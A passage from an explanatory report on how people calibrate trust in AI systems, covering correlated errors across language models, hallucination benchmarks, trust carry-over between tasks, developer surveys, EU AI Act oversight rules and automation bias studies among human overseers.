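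The "double standard" applies only to how much people's opinions changed. Even after reading about a malicious AI, they thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). They already knew that some humans sabotage their employers, so they learned nothing new from reading about another case.

### AI systems that do fail together

*Algorithmic Transference* uses the word "overgeneralize" in its subtitle. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another because agencies build their own or hire various contractors. But they did not measure how often these systems fail together. Two contractors might use the same data or underlying model, in which case a fault in one system is a good reason to suspect the other.

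A simple formula shows how much this matters:

chance that the second system is faulty = r + (1 − r) × p

Here p is the share of such systems that are faulty, and r is the chance that the two systems share whatever would make them faulty. Suppose 10% are faulty. If the two systems have nothing in common, the chance that the second is faulty stays at 10% after someone learns that the first is. If there is a 30% chance that they share a cause, it rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. Someone who estimates 37% is therefore right if there is that 30% chance, but is overgeneralising if the systems have nothing in common.

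Large language models share some causes of failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer considerably more often than the one third of the time expected by chance. Two models from Meta, one probably built on the other, agreed on the wrong answer 97% of the time. In a set of 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more.

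More accurate models also tended to have more of their errors in common. If that pattern has continued, generalising from one leading model to another makes more sense now than when those models came out.

Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes are now known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that this could be due to overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback.

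However, those correlations overstate how much the models' flaws overlap, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had no sources in common.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used 46 difficult science questions with fixed answers. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to choose it consistently. The sample was small, and one comparison, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. Still, the paper warns that agreement between different companies' models is not evidence that they are correct. A user who checks one chatbot's answer with another may get the same wrong answer.

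Shared failures can also affect people who never choose an AI system. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) points out that a job applicant's prospects depend on all the employers that use a hiring algorithm, not just one. It describes research on commercial models that looked for people whom every model gets wrong, which tests of one model at a time would miss. If one algorithm has wrongly rejected an applicant, that applicant may have good reason to worry about the next.

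None of this proves that the participants in the benefits studies were right. Language models that answer science questions may be very different from a program that calculates hours of home care. Models that share errors can also be reliable overall, since two models could each be right 95% of the time and fail on the same 5% of questions. After one fails, a careful user should distrust the other only on similar questions.

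### Separating sound inference from error

Algorithmic transference, or generalising more from one algorithm's failure than from one person's, can also be reasonable when the systems share no cause of failure. One failure is evidence about how good such systems usually are, and most people have much less evidence about government algorithms than about officials. Suppose someone expects 10% of each to be bad, but gives that expectation the weight of 10 past cases for algorithms and 1,000 for officials. Under the Beta-Binomial formula, one bad case raises the estimate for algorithms to 2 in 11, or 18%, and the estimate for officials only to 10.1%.

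The stories may also have encouraged people to hold one algorithm's failure against others. An algorithm usually handles a whole state's claims, so its failure suggests that the state bought and tested it badly, and other states may do the same, whereas an employee who makes mistakes could just be one poor worker among many.

Study 3 suggests that people were at least willing to reason this way, because they generalised less, as they should, when they learned that the algorithms had different makers. Other results look more like mistaken reasoning. In Study 1b, the story was about Britain's Universal Credit payments, and participants then judged a system for US Social Security in Arkansas. These systems should have much less in common than two American states' disability programs, yet the gap between algorithm and person was about the same as in Study 1a. The comparison is only suggestive,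 because the two studies used different stories and kinds of participants.

A proper test would need a group that reads about no failure, and participants would give their estimates as percentages instead of ratings. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to be told that the second system has the same supplier, model or data as the first, or nothing in common with it. They could then compare the estimates with how often pairs of real systems of each kind fail together.

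The test should continue while people watch the second system work, to see whether unfounded doubt fades. It should also cover repairs, because when two agencies share a model and its maker fixes a fault, both agencies' systems may improve. Longoni and colleagues studied only failures, so it remains unknown whether people would extend credit for a repair to other systems as readily as they extend blame for a failure.

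## 2023–2026: trust in chatbots that do many tasks

Unlike a benefits algorithm, which does one job, a chatbot may correct a letter, plan a holiday and explain a blood test for the same person in one afternoon. It can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. People can therefore distrust it on a new task because it failed at an earlier one, or trust it before it has shown it can do the new task well.

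Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies have also begun replacing the models behind their chatbots every few months, so what users have learned from experience goes out of date. Users may also now miss failures entirely, because these models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures what models do when they don't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model can answer a question or decline it. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is in effect a rate of guessing:

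guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

This rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. In December 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a guessing rate of only 4% at its medium effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, with 79% of its answers correct, but its guessing rate was about 57%. That rate can be worked out from its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which was 67. It must therefore have got about 12% of all questions wrong, out of the 21% that it did not get right.

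A model with a low guessing rate isn't necessarily highly reliable. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that knows less but declines to answer more often.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 60 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Declined or partly answered | 9 | 38 |
| Guessing rate | 57% | 5% |
| Share of right-or-wrong answers that are right | 87% | 97% |

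The cautious model is less useful, but its answers need less checking. Someone who got used to it and then switched to Claude Fable 5.2 would get more questions answered, but about one answer in eight would be wrong instead of one in 31. If they habitually accepted whatever the chatbot said, they would accept more wrong answers after switching, even though the new model also gives more correct ones.

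These figures measure how well a model recalls facts. They are weak evidence of how well it writes or plans, and a chatbot that can search the web may do better on the same questions.

### Experience that goes out of date

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate of OpenAI's best model had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A user who had correctly learned that the older model almost never admits ignorance, and expected the same of the new one, would have overestimated its guessing rate by 41 points. Google's rate had earlier fallen by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

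What users learn about a new model soon goes out of date too. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and by late November Artificial Analysis was recommending GPT-6.2 Astra instead on its *GPT-6 Astra* page. On 3 November, Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, described Gemini 4 Carbon as the least likely of the leading models to hallucinate. By 18 November, Google had released a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon.

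Accuracy has changed quickly too. The most accurate model got 57% of the questions right in April 2026, 67% in September and 79% in December, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions in October that had become too easy.

Each time a company replaces a chatbot's model, users have reason to give their past experience less weight, but seldom to ignore it, because the new model may share the old one's flaws. They can adjust only if they know the model has changed. The glass inspectors whose trust closely tracked reliability knew each time they had a new monitor, but a chatbot may look the same after its model is replaced.

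Users are not good at detecting changes in a system's accuracy, so their impression that a chatbot has recently gotten worse is weak evidence that it has. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review the work of systems whose accuracy stayed constant. People who checked a system that found objects in pictures thought it got worse over time, while those who checked one that sorted texts by topic thought it got better.

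Published figures can be confusing as well. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%. OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis's figures measure different things, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would expect the model to be much more reliable than a reader who saw only Artificial Analysis's.

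### Errors that read like answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared how likely a model rated its answers to be right with how confident people were in those answers after reading them with the model's explanations. They measured the gap between each kind of confidence and the answers' accuracy. For example, if people are 90% sure of each of 50 answers and 35 (70%) are right, the gap is 20 points.

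The gap between confidence and accuracy was much smaller for the models than for the people, across several models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mainly overconfident, rating many answers as near certain when the models were right much less often. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations did not include it.

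Unnoticed errors also distort what people learn from using a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gets 85 of 100 questions right and the user spots only 5 of the 15 errors. The user counts 95 successes and concludes that the chatbot is 95% reliable. More use will not correct this estimate, because the user will miss the same share of errors in each new batch of questions.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. It asked the 187 who used chatbots about errors in ChatGPT's answers and showed them an example. The survey itself seems to have made some of them doubt answers they had already received. One person wrote that every answer they had ever had from AI now made them feel insecure. Another, who had used AI to summarise a lot of texts, was wondering whether to give it up.

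Most respondents reacted more calmly. About two-thirds (68%) said they had already met such errors, and 14% weren't sure. Nearly half (49%) said their trust had not changed, while 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust is reasonable in people who expected errors from the start, as some said they did, but others may have dismissed evidence they should have used. The survey can't distinguish these two groups because it included no question about how often people thought ChatGPT was right. Respondents were also recruited through a university and LinkedIn, so they probably knew more about AI than most people.

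About one in ten said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One of them trusted ChatGPT's information completely when a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide when to check an answer, but less so to estimate reliability, because the stakes don't affect how accurate the answer is.

### Three tasks with one assistant

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju came close to measuring both tracking and carry-over in a single experiment. They had 240 American adults use an AI assistant for three tasks, in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

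Each task lasted ten rounds. In each round, people either answered for themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

People carried part of their expectations from one task to the next. If one person finished a task expecting the assistant's accuracy to be 10 percentage points higher than another person did, the gap between them at the start of the next task was about 3 points, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. For example, if one person ended a task believing that the assistant was right 85% of the time and another believed 40%, they would begin the next task 13 to 19 points apart.

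Some of that difference could come from people who give high ratings to everything, the same problem as in the banking-chatbot study. The main analysis partly adjusts for this habit, which may be why its estimate is the lower of the two. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted what people expected on the next one, and this link vanished once the analysis included their beliefs. Performance on one task seems to have affected expectations of the next through the impression it left. However, the assistant always performed worst on grammar, so the experiment doesn't show whether 30% accuracy on travel, for example, would have left the same impression.

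The effect on behaviour was smaller. By the study's estimates, a rise of 13 to 19 points in someone's belief in the assistant would increase their chance of using it from 50% to about 56–58%. People were less likely to use the assistant when they were more confident in their own ability, as in the milk plant.

Within each task, people learned in the right direction but slowly. Before starting, they had said what they would expect of the assistant after one right answer and after one wrong answer. The researchers used these responses to estimate how much weight each person gave to their prior and how far the Beta-Binomial formula would move it. People's expectations moved 52% as far as the formula predicted. For example, a person might expect 70% accuracy, give that expectation as much weight as 10 observed answers, and then see the assistant get 3 of 10 right. The formula would lower the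 expectation to 50%, but a person who updates half as far would still expect about 60%, twice the accuracy they saw.

Part of this slowness may come from the method. The calculation depends on people's answers to hypothetical questions, and many of those answers made little sense; only 3,430 updates from 7,200 rounds passed the strictest checks. Random error in such answers makes people look less responsive than they are. Consistent with this, looser checks, which let in more doubtful answers, gave slightly lower figures of 47% to 49%.

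### When carry-over between tasks makes sense

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, so they think the coefficient c should be zero. But people worked with what appeared to be the same assistant throughout, and how well an assistant does one task is usually some evidence of how well it will do another. Zero would be a fair standard if they had worked with three assistants that had nothing in common.

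How much evidence depends on how closely the two abilities go together across AI systems. If reliability varies about equally on both tasks, the best starting estimate is roughly:

estimate for new task = average AI on new task + r × (estimate for old task − average AI on old task)

Here r is the correlation between the two abilities. Suppose AI systems average 60% on both tasks and r is 0.4. Someone who has concluded that an assistant is right 80% of the time on the first task should expect 60 + 0.4 × 20, or 68%, on the second. The right amount of carry-over is r, so people who carried over 0.3 to 0.4 were wrong to do so if the abilities are unrelated, about right if r is in that range, and too cautious if it is higher.

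The experiment can't settle this because its accuracy levels were scripted. Among real models, r seems to depend on which abilities one compares. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places in both overall ability and factual accuracy. But Claude Fable 5.2 ranks far below the top for declining to guess, so a user impressed by its knowledge can't assume it will admit when it doesn't know an answer.

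A better test of whether people carry over too much trust is whether they carry over less once they have learned that an assistant's performance is uneven. Someone who has seen it get 90% on pictures and then 30% on grammar should carry less trust into the third task than into the second. The main analysis combined the two changes of task, so it does not show whether people did this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that they did. People in that study expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

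Ordinary users also get much less feedback than the 240 participants, who saw the right answer after every round. Biswas and colleagues point out that some real work provides quick feedback, such as writing code, which either runs or doesn't. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement may not find out for weeks, if ever, whether the answer was right. An impression carried over from another task could then last much longer than ten rounds.

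### What one answer suggests about the next

People also have to decide what a single success or failure implies about the other questions they might ask. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI by what they know of other people. Since a person who can't do simple sums is unlikely to manage algebra, they would infer that an AI that fails at something easy is poor at hard things too.

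Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured how many people got each one wrong. They then gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. Whether ChatGPT got a problem right was unrelated to how hard people found it.

Participants then predicted how well either ChatGPT (911 people) or a randomly chosen human (222) would perform. For every extra 10% of people who had failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the human's chance of solving it by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2. They gave a problem's difficulty for humans about half as much weight when predicting ChatGPT, though they should have ignored it for this model. After seeing one of ChatGPT's results, they lost more confidence in it from a failure if the problem was easy, and gained more from a success if the problem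 was hard. Users of target-spotting aids also lost more confidence when an aid missed easy targets.

This can lead people to use AI too much as well as too little. In a second experiment, 117 people delegated 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of people ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when it was a plain "black box". They seem to have inferred from its success on hard problems that it must be good at easy ones. The mistake made only a small difference, since using the AI for all of the final 20 problems would solve about 13, compared with 14 under the best policy.

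Strange errors reduce trust more than understandable ones. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were useless, but half the parents saw ones that were close to the subject of the question. For instance, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Trust fell 75% further among the parents who saw the stranger answers. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of them chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Few people went on to use Dewey, about 6 in the group that saw the stranger answers and 15 in the other.

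Dreyfuss and Raux consider this a mistake, because Dewey is highly accurate overall and its oddest errors don't necessarily mean it is worse. They are right about its average reliability. But parents had some reason to prefer the articles, because an assistant whose failures users can't foresee takes more checking than one that fails predictably, even if both are right equally often.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference across many subjects. In their survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles, and call the pattern in them the human generalization function.

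For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate at all. This can fit with the carry-over between grammar, travel and pictures, because people there saw ten answers in a row instead of one, and small changes can add up. In the earlier example, one wrong answer would lower a slow updater's belief about the task at hand by about 3 points. If 30% of that carried over to another task, the change would be about 1 point, which few people would bother to report.

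Using a statistical model trained on the judgments, Vafa and colleagues found that people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). As with the warning lights in the glass factory, this is what one would expect if people start out thinking the system is mostly right.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse in practice if its users can't tell where it will fail. For example, the user of a model that can do only arithmetic soon learns this, asks it only arithmetic questions, and gets right answers every time. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Its user sees it solve the advanced problems, assumes it can do the basic ones too, and trusts it with all three subjects. If each makes up a third of the questions, a third of the answers are wrong.

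The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's predicted expectations matched what each model got right. GPT-4 scored best when mistakes counted no more than missed opportunities. It scored worst when mistakes counted so heavily that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure it was right, but the scores in that case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. They imply that, on questions each model got wrong, people would give GPT-4 about a 63% chance of success and Alpaca, a much smaller model, about 61%. The expectations also came from the statistical model, not from people who had decided what to use GPT-4 for. The study shows that larger models' mistakes were no easier to foresee, but not that larger models made people's decisions worse.

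### Use rises while trust falls

Software developers use AI heavily and can often test what it produces, so their trust should be among the best informed. The programming website Stack Overflow surveys them every year. Its mid-2025 survey received 49,009 responses, and 47% of those who answered the AI questions used AI tools daily, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The other figures come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

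| Developers who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI tools | 43% | 33% |
| View AI tools favourably | Over 70% | 60% |

Developers may use code they don't trust if testing it is quicker than writing it. But many complained about code that was almost right and took longer to fix than they expected.

The fall in trust while the models were improving is harder to explain. Developers may have given the models harder work. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of small jobs right and 60% of large ones, and a fifth of the jobs are large. Its user sees it succeed 84% of the time. A year later, a better model gets 95% and 65% right, but three-fifths of the jobs are now large, so the user sees it succeed only 77% of the time. The user's trust tracks reliability in actual use, so it falls even though the new model is better at both small and large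 jobs.

The fall could also be due to who answered the survey. Our World in Data notes that the respondents are not a random sample, since people who often visit Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Developers who are happy to use a chatbot may visit less, which would leave sceptics over-represented. The 2026 survey won't make comparison easier, at least for use, because its question was about AI tools and agents "in your role at work" instead of in the development process.

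Employees in general may check AI output too little. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. They also cite a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI output. These rates of checking don't measure trust, since people may also skip the check because the output is trivial or they are busy.

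These surveys can't show whether heavier users are better calibrated. They record whether people trust AI but don't compare that trust with how often the AI those people use is right.

The experiments offer only limited evidence. In the study with three tasks, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy began each task with higher expectations, by about 2 points for each point on the scale. General willingness to trust automation had a larger effect, about 8 points for each point on a five-point scale. People who scored higher on either measure were more trusting, but there was no sign that they were more accurate. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people still had an incomplete picture of an AI's strengths and weaknesses after watching it work.

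A direct test would be to show heavy and light users the same few hundred chatbot answers and ask them how likely each one is to be right. Heavy users would give high estimates for every answer if they were only more trusting, but lower estimates for the wrong answers if experience had taught them where the chatbot fails.

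## 2024–2026: oversight by people who are not experts

Many people who use AI at work also have to supervise it. The user of an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps, may have to approve each step. A city may let software rank housing applications but require an official to approve every decision. The user and the official are non-expert overseers if they lack technical training in the AI or full command of the task. Their trust also affects others. If the official accepts a wrong ranking, a family may lose the chance of a home.

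### What overseers can see

The user of an agent sees its actions one at a time. If the agent is about to delete some old files, the user can read the command first and may soon notice if something important has gone. But a user who doesn't program may not understand the command, and some errors take months to show up. If an agent accidentally switches off a backup, the harm isn't visible until somebody needs the backup.

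An official or worker who signs off on an AI's recommendations sees the case file and the advice, but learns the outcome of only some cases. A loan officer finds out which approved borrowers fail to repay, but not whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. If the AI wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, the officer never learns of those errors, and may trust the system because the loans it approved turned out well.

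Overseeing an AI tool can also narrow what officials think about. Benk and Sokol argue that when a tool offers a single output to accept or reject, the AI has in effect made the choice. The person may then overlook larger questions about how to make the decision and what its goals are. For example, a social worker who has to confirm a family's risk score may think hard about the score without asking whether the family needs an investigation or a nursery place.

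Citizens and jurors judge a system from news reports, published statistics and witnesses, and they seldom hear about the cases that went well. Even so, three-quarters of American adults want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. Jurors in England and Wales face an added difficulty because the law presumes that a computer was working properly.

### What the AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them. Its main oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

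Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Makers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

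Article 4 covers AI literacy and is not limited to high-risk systems. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure their staff knew enough about AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes how the EU weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

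In December 2026, Article 4 applied but Articles 14 and 26 did not. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on how makers manage quality.

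These duties mainly concern officials and workers. The Act places no duties on someone who uses an agent at home for personal purposes, and a coding agent at work would not normally count as high-risk. The Act does less for citizens. An organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell them so, but they don't learn from this how often the system is wrong.

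In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. Green proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and that the public be able to review this evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm.

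The AI Act partly meets this objection by requiring human overseers to have competence and authority. Its duty to make overseers aware of automation bias helps less, because an overseer who knows about the bias still doesn't know which outputs are wrong and may doubt all of them equally.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If each checker alone would miss 30% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 9% would get past both. But suppose that in 20% of false matches the two faces are so alike that everyone is fooled, and that each checker independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each would still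 miss 30%, but about 21% would get past both.

### Fifty actions without an error

It is harder to judge an agent's reliability by checking its work when errors are rare. Suppose an agent gets 1 action in 100 wrong, and each user carefully checks 50 actions. About 60% of users would see no errors (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). The rest would see at least one error in 50, which is a rate of 2% or more, at least twice the true rate.

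| True error rate | Chance of seeing no error in 50 checks | Chance of seeing no error in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 50 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 6 in 100 | 5% | Almost none |

The last row shows that a clean record is weak evidence of a low error rate. An agent that gets 6% of its actions wrong has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 50 checks without an error, so 50 clean cases rule out only error rates above about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives the approximate limit, so a user would need about 300 clean cases to rule out a rate above 1%.

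Users also can't tell a good agent from a better one by checking 50 cases. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an agent errs once in 100 actions or once in 1,000. After 50 checks that find no errors, the probability that it is the better agent rises only from 50% to 61%. Yet over 10,000 actions, the worse agent would make about 90 more errors. Lucas and colleagues note that people are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability, so users may miss a small difference like this even when they have enough evidence to detect it.

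These calculations assume that the user recognises every error. A user who notices only half of the errors has a 78% chance of seeing none in 50 actions, and finding no errors is then consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%.

When errors are this rare, much of what people believe about them comes from their prior expectations. For example, two users might each give their prior the weight of 10 observed actions. One has had years of bad software and expects the agent to be right 60% of the time, while the other expects 99%. After both see 50 actions without an error, the Beta-Binomial formula puts their estimates at 93% and 99.8%. These imply error rates of about 1 in 15 and 1 in 600, a 40-fold difference despite the same evidence. If the agent really errs once in 100 actions, the first user greatly overestimates its error rate and the second greatly underestimates it.

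Distrust carried over from unreliable software may make the first user check more, which could be useful, but general suspicion doesn't help anyone choose which actions to check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 10 wrong, and 8 of those errors are among the 100 actions that change or delete data. The figures in the table hold only if users recognise every error they check.

| User | Actions checked | Errors caught, on average |
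|---|---|---|
| Trusting, checks at random | 200 | 2 |
| Distrustful, checks at random | 400 | 4 |
| Checks only changes to data | 100 | 8 |

The distrustful user does twice as much work as the trusting user and catches twice as many errors. The last user does a quarter of the distrustful user's work but catches twice as many errors as that user, because the last user can better tell which actions to trust. Experience with unreliable software could even lead people to check in the wrong places if it taught them to watch for crashes rather than wrong answers. These are inferences from the arithmetic and earlier findings. Testing them directly would require recording which actions people check after using good or bad software.

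### What experience does to overseers

Experience could still help if it taught people where errors are likely. The evidence on this covers experience with one tool, general knowledge of AI, and skill at the task.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

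These habits are compatible, because a user who approves every action can reject a bad one, whereas a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Experienced users may have stopped checking every small step equally closely and begun to watch for signs of trouble. That makes sense if trouble is easy to see, but the figures don't show whether these users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. Experienced users may also give the agent different work, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it before they became experienced. Many experienced users are also programmers, who can judge the agent's work better than most people can.

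General knowledge of AI seems to affect people's reliance on it unevenly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate how much they understand.

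If knowledge causes this pattern, a short course on AI could turn a cautious overseer into one who accepts too much. That would be a problem for Article 4, which calls for literacy measures but doesn't require any particular level. But the study didn't assign people their knowledge of AI, so those who know a little may also differ from those who know nothing in age, work or general liking for technology. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people's decisions were affected by how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be, so knowledge is only part of the explanation.

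*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had already taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers gave the doctors six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points.

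A substantial problem remained after the doctors in the trial had 20 hours of training. Every doctor took the course, so the result doesn't show whether it helped. The doctors also knew more about medicine than most non-expert overseers know about the decisions they check.

Skill at the task offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misjudged more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions.

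Errors were far more common in these trials than in the agent example. In real work, an overseer might go weeks between errors, and the factory and cockpit studies suggest that people miss more failures when a machine is highly reliable and they have other things to do. But doctors may take more care with a real patient than with a written case. Experience can also make people too distrustful, as it may have with the national security professionals who ignored good forecasts.

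### Explaining a system's limits

If overseers can't learn enough by watching, someone could tell them where the system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 people in the UK who had no special training. Each person saw 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI system's estimate of how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

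Before the task, some participants saw no examples, while others saw predictions the AI had made with high or low confidence. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. This group rated individual predictions differently from participants who saw no examples. On a general trust questionnaire, however, the groups did not differ significantly after the analysis adjusted for participants' existing characteristics, such as their general willingness to trust AI.

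The different introductions had only a small effect on calibration. They explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between people's ratings of individual predictions and the AI's actual performance, while the set of images people happened to see explained about 31% to 33%.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the predictions were, but some of that larger figure comes from the way they measured calibration. Someone who rates every prediction at 70%, without noticing how good the predictions are, will be perfectly calibrated on average for a set in which the AI is right 70% of the time and off by 20 points for a set in which it is right half the time. The ratings themselves are better evidence that people noticed, because the image sets explained about 6% or 7% of the variation in them.

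The study found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 images. This is unsurprising, because participants never learned which predictions were right. The researchers also couldn't get dependable estimates from the statistical models they had planned to use to measure changes in calibration. The result therefore doesn't prove that practice is useless. The participants were in a similar position to someone who checks moles with a phone app and never has them examined.

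Nobody in the study had to act on a prediction, so the study didn't measure the effect on reliance. A person might rate a prediction slightly lower after learning about the AI's limits and still decide not to see a doctor. The warning would also need to help people recognise risky cases. A warning that blurred photographs can cause errors is useful because anyone can see that a photograph is blurred, but a warning that the system performs poorly on one rare type of lesion would be little use to a person who can't recognise that lesion.

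### Stating accuracy and confidence

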